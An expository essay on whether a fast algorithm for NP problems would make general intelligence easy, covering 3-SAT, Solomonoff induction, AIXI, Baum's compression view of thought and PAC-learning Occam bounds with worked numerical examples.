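# Compact models, planning and general intelligence: what computational complexity shows

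## The claim and the ideas behind it

Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Some researchers have used it to ask how hard it is to build general intelligence, the ability to do well at many kinds of task. They describe an intelligent agent as one that finds a small model that explains what it has observed, then searches for actions that reach its goals according to that model. Both searches seem to belong to NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check once found. If so, a fast method for solving NP problems would provide most of what general intelligence requires.

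An explicit version of this claim comes from an April 2011 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Alex Flint opened it with the question *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, meaning a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem. One commenter replied that such an algorithm would make AI easy because a machine could use it for "efficient learning" and "efficient planning". Efficient learning meant finding a compact model that reproduces the sensory data so far, within a given error. Efficient planning meant finding actions that, according to that model, will produce a wanted outcome with good probability in a set number of steps. Learning would yield things like the laws of physics and human psychology, and planning would yield the steps that raise, say, the output of a paperclip factory. The claim covered only competence. The commenter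 thought that an AI with no regard for human welfare would become comparatively easy to build, but that it would still be difficult to build one that reliably shares human aims.

Another participant used the Fibonacci numbers to show why a small model should be able to predict anything. If a machine is given 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and a hundred more terms, and searches for the smallest circuit that outputs them, it finds the rule that each term is the sum of the two before it, because that rule is much shorter than a table of the numbers. The rule also gives terms that the machine has never seen. A compact model is a program or circuit like this one, much shorter than the data it reproduces or predicts. Model induction means finding a compact model from data, and planning means searching for actions that reach a stated goal according to a model.

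The idea predates the thread. In his 2005 survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, the complexity theorist Aaronson complained that people expected a fast algorithm for NP problems to improve airline schedules and the packing of trucks. He thought it would do far more, such as find the smallest circuits that output the historical record of the stock market, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. He considered it conceivable that people could study these circuits to get rich on Wall Street, retrace evolution or produce a thirty-eighth play, because people can broadly understand what they can compress, and can predict what they understand. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, made the learning half of the claim in 2009, in a passage that cplxphil (2009) copied to a newsgroup in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*. Fortnow wrote that if fast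 algorithms for NP problems exist, learning comes down to finding the smallest program consistent with the data, and vision, language comprehension and translation become trivial.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length n of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. One example is deciding whether a road network connects two towns. An algorithm can start at one town, mark its neighbours, then mark their neighbours, and continue until it finds no new towns. Exponential growth is much faster than polynomial growth. At n = 100, n³ is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

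A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90. The number 89 is a certificate, because one division confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633. For a number with hundreds of digits, the division is still quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the divisor. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, which is still open, asks whether every problem in NP is also in P.

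In 3-SAT the input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here is a small formula:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Setting x and y to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever z is, and that assignment is the certificate. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all becomes infeasible somewhere below a hundred variables. Some formulas have no solution. For example, x, y and z, each with or without "not", can form eight clauses, and every assignment breaks exactly one of them. Every formula with a solution has a short certificate, but nobody knows of a kind of evidence that is equally short for every formula without one.

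3-SAT matters because every other problem in NP translates into it. For example, to translate the question of whether three colours suffice for a map, each country gets three variables ("France is red", "France is green", "France is blue") and a clause that makes at least one of them true. For each pair of neighbours and each colour, another clause stops both from having that colour, with one term repeated to bring the clause up to three. Some assignment satisfies the formula exactly when the map has a valid colouring. Stephen Cook proved that every NP problem has such a translation. According to a reply under *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (2019), he also formulated the P versus NP question in the same paper.

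A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Either all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, therefore, or none do. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and *P vs. NP for Dummies*, a post on Aaronson's blog, also lists laying out microchips, scheduling flights and searching for short proofs of theorems. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard. A fast method for it would settle whether any tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, which is an NP question, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest. An NP solver is a hypothetical device that answers every NP question quickly, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be one.

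Most experts doubt that such an algorithm exists. Aaronson calls P ≠ NP the standard opinion and adds that nobody has any idea where to begin proving it. Even P = NP would not be enough for the claim about AI, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless. Aaronson therefore also states the hardness assumption for inputs of a definite size. He conjectures that no physical procedure can decide in general, within 10⁸⁰ seconds and with a two-thirds chance of being right, whether a graph with 10⁸ points contains 10⁷ points that are all linked to one another.

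The words "in general" matter because NP-hardness is about the worst case, which is the time an algorithm needs on the hardest inputs of a given length. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for 3-SAT is slow on some formulas, but we can't conclude from this how many such formulas there are or whether they come up in practice. Even a formula with a million variables is trivial if each clause contains at least one variable without a "not", because setting every variable to true satisfies it. Aaronson notes that known heuristics for 3-SAT solve some instances quickly and fail on others.

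Average-case difficulty is a separate question, and it is defined only for a given distribution of inputs. In a random 3-SAT formula with as many clauses as variables, many variables appear only with "not" or only without it. Setting each of these variables to satisfy its clauses cannot make any other clause false, so one can remove the satisfied clauses and repeat the process. On nearly all such formulas, this procedure removes every clause. 3-SAT is therefore easy on this distribution, even though it is NP-hard. Anyone who infers from NP-hardness that intelligence is hard to build has to specify which inputs an intelligent agent faces.

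### Induction and planning as a definition of intelligence

An NP solver can only solve problems that somebody has stated exactly, and "be intelligent" is not such a problem. Hutter (2003) makes the same point about unlimited computing power in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It would make perfect chess and NP-complete problems trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those as well-defined problems. His theory is an attempt to state all of them at once, and it is the most exact version of the two-part view of intelligence so far.

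Its learning half is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed from the 1960s on. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A million ones in a row have a low K, because a short program prints them. A typical string of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, since nothing much shorter than the string reproduces it. Solomonoff turned this into a way of predicting. Feed U with random bits as its program, and let ξ(x) be the probability that its output begins with x:

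ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program gets four times the weight of a 12-bit one, so short explanations dominate, but every explanation that fits the data keeps some weight. Comparing ξ for the string extended by 0 with ξ for the string extended by 1 gives a prediction of the next bit.

Solomonoff proved a bound on this predictor's total error. Suppose the data come from a probability distribution μ that some program can compute. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit. The expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ), leaving aside a constant. If K(μ), the length of the shortest description of μ, is 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347. On average, the prediction is then off by more than 0.1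 on at most about 35,000 steps, however long the sequence runs. The theorem assumes only that μ is computable, and it doesn't limit how long the predictions take to compute.

Hutter added actions. In each cycle k his agent performs an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The agent, which he calls AIXI, picks its action by this rule, with m as the last cycle that it looks ahead to:

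aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_xₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_xₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_xₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ)

The agent considers every action it could take now, every percept that might follow, the best action after that, and so on to the horizon. It adds up the rewards along each branch, weights each total by the branch's probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total. The alternating maxima and sums are the planning, and the factor ξ is the induction. ξ is Solomonoff's sum taken over programs that receive the agent's actions as input and print its percepts. Each program is therefore a candidate world model, a model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions.

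A small example shows how the two work together. An agent can press a left or a right button, it looks only one step ahead, and two programs fit its history. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. The other is 12 bits long and predicts nothing for the left and 5 for the right. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 1.0 for the right. AIXI presses the right button, although the more probable model predicts no reward there, because the possible reward is large enough to outweigh its lower probability. If no reward comes, the longer program no longer fits the history and the agent switches to the left button. AIXI never settles on one model before it plans, and with a longer horizon it will press buttons to gain information. The LessWrong version picks a model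 and then a plan, and its author conceded that the machine would need a small addition to choose its own experiments.

Hutter has a weaker case for his acting agent, AIXI, than Solomonoff had for the predictor. He shows that no other policy (a rule that picks each action from what the agent has observed so far) does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But he also notes that no acting agent can have error bounds like Solomonoff's. For example, if the first press of a button fixes all later rewards, an agent that chooses wrongly learns of its mistake too late to correct it. Hutter also presents a "claim" that AIXI is optimal in some stronger, universal sense, but he says only that he expects this to be true.

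The same machinery gives a definition of intelligence. Hutter calls one policy at least as intelligent as another if, after any history, its expected reward under ξ is at least as high. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter put a number in place of the ordering. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the intelligence of a policy π is

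Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Simple environments count for more, and no single environment settles the score.

Hutter's ordering ranks agents by how well they do across computable environments, weighted by simplicity, and AIXI is defined as the agent that does best by that standard. Its top rank is therefore not evidence that intelligence is induction plus planning. The Legg–Hutter measure uses the same weighting, and it depends only on the rewards an agent earns. A policy that earned them by reflex, with no model or search, would score the same as one that earned them by planning.

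### What AIXI leaves open

No computer can run AIXI. K and ξ are both uncomputable, because knowing which programs print a given string requires knowing which programs ever halt. Even if an oracle supplied ξ, planning would still involve a tree of actions and percepts. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of fifty steps, that tree has 4⁵⁰ branches, or about 10³⁰.

To get something computable, Hutter constructed AIXItl, which is compared only with programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. AIXItl first goes through all strings up to some length and keeps those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overestimates its reward. It discards programs longer than l. Then, in every cycle, it runs each remaining program for t steps and performs the action with the highest estimate. Hutter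 proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. Performance here is measured by the reward estimates that can be proved not to be too high.

The computation time per cycle grows as t · 2ˡ. For l = 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. The search through the proofs, which happens once at the start, takes even longer, because the proofs are much longer than the programs. Computability alone is therefore of little practical use here. AIXItl is an algorithm that always delivers its next action after a finite time, but Hutter himself thinks that a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best.

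He writes that he has reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions", and he treats the separation of data from computing time as one of the main insights of the theory. His example is AIXI seeing a message encrypted with RSA, a scheme whose security rests on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The rule for decrypting is short, since the public key determines the factors and the factors determine the message, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. But applying the rule requires finding the factors, and no practical amount of computing does that for a large enough key.

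An NP solver would close this gap. The factors of a number, for example, are a certificate that one multiplication can check. The two exponential terms in AIXItl's running time also come from blind search, one for a short program and the other for a proof that the program's estimates are never too high. Given a program and a proof, a computer can check them in a time that depends on t and the length of the proof, not on 2ˡ. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked how good induction could be with "a mere NP oracle" in place of the uncomputable one that Solomonoff's method needs. The claim that an NP solver makes AI easy amounts to the optimistic answer that both induction and planning could be very good.

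### Baum and the cost of compactness

Hutter left open how much computation is needed, and the physicist Eric Baum built his theory around that question. He summed up his book *What Is Thought?* (2004) in a sentence, quoted by Palermo (2020) in *Book Review*, saying that meaning amounts to "capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world" and that thinking is entirely a matter of meaning. On this view, a mind understands the world when it runs a program that is far smaller than the experience it is based on and that works because the world has a simple underlying structure. A program this small has no room to memorise the problems it has met, as a large one could, so if it copes with them, Baum expects it to cope with new problems of the same kind.

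According to Baum, evolution did most of the searching. He estimated the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, and the number of creatures that lived and died on the way to humans at very roughly 10³⁵. If evolution had tried programs in order of length, that many trials would have taken it only a little past 100 bits. But if a cleverer search could find the best program of n bits after looking at n⁴ candidates, 80 million bits would take about 4 × 10³¹ trials, fewer than the number of creatures. Baum offered the n⁴ figure as a supposition and named no algorithm that achieves it. Palermo suggests that hill climbing, which improves a candidate in small steps, might do about as well if the program found need not be the very best. He also doubts how far the comparison goes, since genes have to build creatures that reproduce, which is a different task from printing a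 fixed set of data.

In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum (2008) defines understanding a domain as the ability to produce programs rapidly for new problems in it, and holds that this ability arises from concise code. He says that, in learning theorists' experience, finding such code is NP-hard for any interesting class of programs. He concludes that programmers have no more hope of writing it by hand than of solving other huge NP-hard problems that way. He considers simulated evolution hopeless as well, now citing an estimate of 10⁴⁴ creatures, and therefore proposes that people and software build the code together, module by module.

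Aaronson uses Baum's thesis to show how much an NP solver could do. If the mind is a bundle of shortcuts that evolution cobbled together over a billion years for finding succinct descriptions, then a general method for finding such descriptions would make people "almost like gods". Both start from the premise that intelligence is largely compression, but they draw different conclusions, neither of which follows from the other. Baum infers that intelligence is very hard to design, while Aaronson infers that an NP solver would be absurdly powerful, which is one of his reasons for thinking that there will never be one.

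Much of AI research divides along similar lines. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) distinguishes learners, which derive a function from data or experience, from solvers, such as planners, which take a model as input and compute an answer from it. He writes that all the models solvers work on are intractable in the worst case, and that research on solvers consists of exploiting the structure of each problem to hold off exponential growth in computation as far as possible. He thinks that robust general systems will need both learners and solvers. Unlike Baum's learners, though, the successful learners of the time were mostly model-free. They learned directly what to do or how good a position was, without first learning how the world works.

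### Three questions

It is easy to run together three questions about this view of intelligence, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether model induction and planning are enough for general intelligence. The LessWrong commenter thought so, apart from "a few tricky parts" about agents that reason about themselves. AIXI supports the idea only partly, because its formula takes the reward as given and assumes unlimited computing time. Someone would still have to tell a machine with an NP solver what counts as data, how large a model may be and which outcome to aim for.

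Whether general intelligence requires the two abilities is a separate question. A machine could have both and be intelligent, while other machines produce the same behaviour in another way. The Legg–Hutter measure is compatible with this because it depends only on rewards, and Geffner's model-free learners show that a program can become very good at a game without being given a plan or building an explicit model. Any agent that does well in enough environments may still turn out to have learned a model of them, whether or not its designers intended it to. That would have to be proved or observed, because it can't be established by definition.

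Baum treats the difficulty of finding the smallest model and the best plan as a measure of how difficult intelligence is to build. Even if both problems are NP-hard, it follows that intelligence is hard to build only if an intelligent agent must solve them exactly, or nearly so, and if the instances it encounters are hard. Evolution produced human minds without, as far as anyone knows, an NP solver, so at least one of these conditions fails for human intelligence, unless evolution's search was lucky or enormous. An NP solver might well make AI easy, but it does not follow that AI is hard without one.

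## Why an NP solver would find predictive models and plans

The first step in the argument is to state learning and planning as NP problems, which is easy. Showing that a small model found this way would predict anything is harder and requires assumptions about the data, some of which often fail.

### Finding a model

Take a machine with a long record of data. The question for the solver is:

Is there a program of at most N bits that reproduces these data with at most E errors, in at most K steps?

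The certificate is the program. To check it, a computer counts its bits, runs it for K steps, compares the output with the record and counts the errors. This takes little more than K steps, so the question is in NP as long as K is at most a fixed power of the length of the data.

Without the limit on steps, no algorithm could answer the question in general, just as none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. With the limit, a program still running after K steps fails the check. The drawback is that this excludes short models that need more than K steps to run.

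In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson describes the same device in a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. No procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. But a computer can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. Gödel asked whether a machine could do it in time proportional to n or n². If so, he wrote, one could choose n so large that a "no" would leave no reason to think further about the problem. A "no" from an NP solver would be just as useful in learning, because a machine could stop looking for a million-bit program once it knew that none fits the data within a generous number of steps. When a trial-and-error search fails to find such a program, one may still exist.

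A "yes" shows only that a fitting program exists, but more questions can find one. Suppose that some program of at most a million bits fits. Binary search finds the smallest length that works in about twenty questions, first testing about 500,000 bits, then about 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the answer. The next question is whether a fitting program of exactly that length begins with 0. If so, the first bit is set to 0, and otherwise it must be 1. The remaining bits are found the same way, one at a time. If the smallest length is 3 and only 011 fits, the answers are "yes" for programs that begin with 0, "no" for 00 and "no" for 010, which leaves 011. Each of these is again an NP question, because the rest of the program is a certificate. Finding every bit of a million-bit program takes a million questions, which is polynomial in the program's length.

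The question turns into a 3-SAT formula because K steps of a computer can be written out as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate becomes a few clauses. For example, a gate that outputs c when a and b are both true becomes

(not a or not b or c) and (a or not c) and (b or not c)

In this formula, the data are fixed values and the bits of the program are unknown variables, so any satisfying assignment contains a program that fits the data. If the 3-SAT algorithm outputs a satisfying assignment as well as "yes" or "no", a single run produces the whole program.

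Without a solver, the obvious method is to try every program. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. At a billion programs a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

### Finding a plan

Once the machine has a world model, it can ask:

Is there a sequence of at most T actions that reaches the goal in this model?

Here the certificate is the list of actions. The computer checks it by running the model once for each action and testing whether the last predicted situation meets the goal. Someone has to write this test, but it can be short, such as whether the factory makes more than 10,000 paperclips a day, and it doesn't have to list every acceptable outcome.

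The machine can recover the plan in the same way as the program. Say there are four possible actions and some plan of at most thirty steps works. Finding the length of the shortest plan takes five questions. Finding each step then takes at most three more, because if no working plan begins with any of the first three actions, one must begin with the fourth. The total is at most 95 questions. There are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, plans of thirty steps, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 37 years. This form of planning assumes that the model specifies exactly what each action does. A plan that has to respond to chance and to new observations can't be a fixed list of actions.

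The machine has to choose a model before the goal enters the search. A single NP question could ask for both a program that fits the data and a plan that reaches the goal in that program. But many programs usually fit the data if N or E leaves any slack, and the solver could return one in which the goal happens to be easy, such as one where switching off the lights doubles the output of paperclips.

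### Why a small model that fits also predicts

A table of past data fits that data perfectly but predicts nothing about new cases. The theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant began in 1984, helps determine when a rule that fits past data can be trusted to predict new data. Aaronson illustrates it with a bank that has the credit histories of past customers, knows which of them defaulted on a loan, and needs a rule to predict which new customers will default. The theory assumes that past and new customers are independent random draws from the same distribution, and that the bank has fixed in advance a set H of rules to consider.

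Let ε be the error rate that the bank accepts on new customers, and δ the probability it accepts of ending up with a worse rule than that. Suppose the number m of past customers satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules in H. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m customers is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new ones. This result is often called the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit.

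In the proof, a rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random customer right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets m independent customers right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is less than |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

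If the bank wants to be 99% sure that its error rate is at most 5%, then ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A simple type of rule is a list of conditions, such as "has a job, owns a home, has never defaulted". With n yes-or-no attributes, each one must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3ⁿ rules of this type, plus one that contradicts itself and is never true (Juba and Basich, 2015, *Lecture 6*). For twenty attributes that is about 3.5 billion rules, yet the bound is only 532 customers. If H instead contained every possible way of sorting customers by those twenty attributes, the bound would be 14.5 million customers, although only about a million different customer profiles exist. The bank can learn from a sample because H is restricted.

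The same calculation applies to programs, which are a much larger class than lists of conditions. There are about 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits. The natural logarithm of that number is 70, which gives a bound of about 1,500 examples. The bound rises to about 13.9 million examples for programs of up to a million bits, and to 1.1 billion for programs of 80 million bits, Baum's estimate for human DNA. Each additional bit adds about 14 examples to the bound.

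The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which is roughly the number of bits in one hypothesis. Aaronson counts this among the most important features of the bound, and it is why a search through 10³⁰ programs doesn't need 10³⁰ examples. Reducing the risk δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only about 320 more examples, but no finite amount of data brings either ε or δ to zero.

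The bound also shows why memorising examples does not guarantee accurate predictions. A program that stores m yes-or-no answers in a table is about m bits long. A program of that length would need about 14m examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, but there are only m. By contrast, a 100-bit program that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.75%, with 99% confidence.

The machine finds out the length of the smallest fitting program only after seeing the data, but H has to be fixed beforehand. A simple fix is to divide the permitted risk δ among all lengths in advance, with a smaller share for longer programs, and apply the bound to each length separately. For a 100-bit program, this increases the number of examples needed by fewer than 200.

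It's less clear how far the theorem justifies a preference for simplicity. Aaronson thinks it comes closer to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor than one might expect, at least if "simple" means "short". The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the proof only needs H to have few members. The bound still holds if we number all rules and admit only those with prime numbers, even though most of those rules are enormously long programs. It would hold just as well for a random selection of the same density. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) write in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the early papers and textbooks could easily lead readers to think these results were meant to justify Occam's razor.

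Shalizi's point seems right, but it barely weakens the case for an NP solver. If we picked 2¹⁰⁰ long programs at random, we could trust any that fitted 1,500 examples, but almost certainly none would fit. Short programs are worth searching because much of the world appears to follow short rules, which is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't prove.

### Learning as compression

A solver would find the very smallest program, which is more than learning needs. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that a fast way of finding a nearly smallest hypothesis that fits the data is enough for fast PAC learning. "Nearly" leaves a lot of room. As Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, state the condition, the hypothesis may have up to m^α · s^β bits, where s is the length of the true rule and α is less than 1. The hypothesis may therefore grow with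 the data, as long as it grows more slowly. Computer scientists call a method that meets this condition an Occam algorithm, and it needs at most

m = max( (2/ε) ln(1/δ), ((2 ln 2) s^β / ε)^(1/(1−α)) )

examples. Suppose the true rule has 100 bits, β is 1 and ε and δ are as before. If the algorithm always returns a hypothesis no longer than the true rule, α is 0 and about 2,800 examples are enough. If it is sloppy and α is ½, the formula gives 7.7 million examples, and the hypothesis may be as long as 277,000 bits. An NP solver would save a lot of data here, but a poor compressor can still learn if it has enough examples.

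The reverse also holds for many classes of rules. Board and Pitt (1992) showed in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* that if a class is PAC-learnable and closed under exception lists, an Occam algorithm exists for it. Roughly, a class is closed under exception lists if adding "except in these cases" to any of its rules gives another rule in the class. In the proof, the learner trains on random draws from the sample and returns a rule that is wrong on a small part of the sample. Adding those mistakes to the rule as exceptions makes it correct on the whole sample. If the learner needs 1/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, then for a sample of a million examples it can train on about 1,000 and leave about 1,000 exceptions. Those 2,000 examples are enough to reconstruct all million answers, because a learner that uses no randomness always produces the same rule from the same training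 data.

Some classes lack this property, including threshold circuits, which are networks of units that fire when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. Li and colleagues therefore proved a version that needs only a majority vote of three rules. The learner first produces a rule that errs on some examples, then a second that gets all of those right. The third gets right every example that either of the first two got wrong, so every example has at least two correct votes. Their version also covers learners that take more than polynomial time.

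At first it was unclear how general the 1992 theorem was, because Board and Pitt had used one particular definition of PAC learning and the length of their compressed hypothesis could depend on the permitted risk δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) showed that their definition is equivalent to the usual ones and constructed an Occam algorithm whose output length does not depend on δ. For these classes, then, learning is possible exactly when compression is, although the compressed version can be far from the smallest possible and the learner need not have searched for it.

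All of this assumes clean data. Sakakibara, in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, points out how strongly the early results depend on that, and extends the method to examples with errors in them. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, even the true rule doesn't fit. The machine should then look for the program with the fewest errors, which the allowance E in the NP question already permits. What matters now is how far a program's error rate on the sample can stray from its real one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that a given program strays by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Summing this over all programs in H, as in the earlier proof, gives

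m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

For programs of up to 100 bits, this is about 15,000 examples, ten times as many as with clean data. Even with noise, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the length of the program.

### Stock prices, Shakespeare and overfitting

Aaronson remarked that an NP solver could find the smallest circuits for the stock market, the human genome and Shakespeare. A commenter on LessWrong didn't see how a circuit overfitted to any of these would help. A model overfits when it reproduces the accidents of its data along with the pattern, as a table does. The reply was the Fibonacci example, whose 108 numbers take up about 4,000 bits in binary. The program for them is far smaller, so it has no room to store accidents.

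Another participant in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* found this "a bit poetic", because we know beforehand that the Fibonacci numbers have a simple formula, but we don't know this about share prices or the genome. The smallest circuit for them might explain very little. The participant added that the shortest description would use any regularity in the data, so the machine could also use that regularity to make predictions, but that the old regularities would vanish once several traders had such machines.

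The sceptical half of that comment is stronger than it looks when applied to the stock market. Suppose a rule could correctly predict on 52% of days whether the market will rise or fall. The rule would be valuable to a trader, but over forty years, or about 10,000 trading days, it would shorten the record of rises and falls by only about 12 bits, because 52% is so close to chance. If stating the rule takes more than 12 bits, the smallest program for the record will leave it out. Minute-by-minute prices of many shares would give the solver more data, but a weak pattern needs a very long record before it saves more bits than it takes to describe.

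Aaronson is more careful in *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (2008) than he was in 2005. He imagines searching all settings of a neural network for those that best predict past share prices. He writes that these settings would not be guaranteed to beat the market in future, but would be a decent bet as long as nobody else knew them. Even this is optimistic if the network is large. A network with 1,000 adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has 16,000 bits of settings, more than enough to store 10,000 rises and falls. The solver might return a perfect fit, and the Occam bound would give no reason to trust it. The search would have to be limited to small networks, as in the original question, and might find none that fits.

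Aaronson also concedes that the shortest program for Shakespeare's works might be only a very good text compressor. He argues that if a shorter program existed, perhaps one that starts from a simulation of Shakespeare's brain, the search would find that instead. His example allows the program 100 million operations. The complete works have roughly five million characters, which leaves about twenty operations per character, far too few to simulate a brain. The limit K would have to be much higher, which would also make the question longer.

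### When new data differ from old

Aaronson considers the fixed distribution the most serious drawback among the theorem's assumptions. He thinks PAC learning describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, or an employer who looks for the traits of successful hires, but not Einstein, who predicted phenomena unlike anything yet observed. He agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that science looks for explanations that also work in new or hypothetical situations, such as the sudden disappearance of the Sun. He calls finding a mathematical theory of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem.

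The theorem does not cover the Fibonacci example. The 109th number comes after the first 108 and is larger than any of them, so it is not a random draw from the same source. Solomonoff's error bound does apply to the example, because his theorem allows data that arrive in a fixed order.

Aaronson also discusses a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1955, which shows the difficulty in a purer form. The emeralds found so far fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and, equally well, the hypothesis that emeralds are green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. The second hypothesis is longer in English, but it would be shorter in a language with the word "grue" for "green until 2030, then blue". The choice of language matters less with programming languages, because an interpreter of fixed length translates one into another. If the interpreter has 1,000 bits, changing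 the language adds at most about 14,000 examples to the Occam bound at an error rate of 5%. Aaronson thinks the rest of the riddle is more about the world than about our words. Still, no emerald found before 2030 can refute the second hypothesis, and the bound doesn't cover emeralds found afterwards, because the sample contains none.

An NP solver could do better than this with a different method. The machine predicts each new item by a majority vote of all programs of up to 100 bits that have been right so far and that answer within K steps. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining programs were wrong, and they drop out. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs at the start, so if one of them is always right, the vote can be wrong at most 100 times, whatever the source or order of the data. No computer can count that many votes one by one, but Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s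 that a computer with an NP solver can quickly estimate such counts to within a few percent, which is enough for nearly the same guarantee. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the limit on its errors is proportional to the length of the true program. It might still be wrong about the first blue emerald, but not about thousands of them.

Planning makes the problem worse, because an agent's own actions change what it sees. A model trained on a factory's ordinary days may have an error rate of 5% on such days. If its errors were independent, a plan of thirty steps would go entirely as predicted only about one time in five. Raising that to nine times in ten would require an error rate of about 0.35% per step, and the bound for programs of up to 100 bits would rise from 1,500 examples to about 21,000. But the errors won't be independent of the plan. The solver searches for any sequence of actions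 that reaches the goal according to the model, including sequences that reach it only because the model is wrong. If the model mistakenly predicts that a press can run at ten times its normal speed, a plan for more paperclips will probably include running it at that speed.

In that case, the machine needs experiments. A failed plan is a counterexample that rules out the model behind it, and the machine can then search for a new model that fits the enlarged record. Aaronson mentions two lines of research that go beyond basic PAC theory by letting the learner experiment. Dana Angluin studied how to learn simple machines by asking questions and receiving counterexamples, and she and her colleagues later studied how to learn a circuit by setting its wires to chosen values. An agent with an NP solver would also have to act on the world and observe the results, and some of its failures could be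 harmful.

### Whether there is a compact model, and how fast the solver must be

A solver can find a small model only if one exists, and most data have none. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. The claim therefore assumes that the data an intelligent agent encounters are unusual, and human success at science and everyday prediction suggests that many of them are. It also assumes that the model runs within K steps, which is a stronger condition. The laws of physics may fit on a page, but using them to predict next month's weather from the position of every molecule would take far too many steps.

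Scientific theories often contain constants that can take any value in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many hypotheses and the bound in its simple form doesn't apply. Rounding the constants would make the number of hypotheses finite, but that number would depend on how finely they were rounded. According to Aaronson, the better solution is to replace ln|H| with a multiple of the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x lies between a and b" can label two points in all four ways, but with three points, no such rule gives yes for the outer two and no for the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many of them. If the VC dimension is infinite, some distributions make learning impossible with any amount of data and any solver.

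The last assumption is that the solver is fast in practice. Aaronson notes that polynomial time has matched practical speed so often, despite possible exceptions like n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, that theorists became comfortable treating the two as the same. The blog post *Reasons to care* (2013) argues that even after a proof that P ≠ NP, the next task would be to estimate more precisely how many operations problems like 3-SAT need at each length n.

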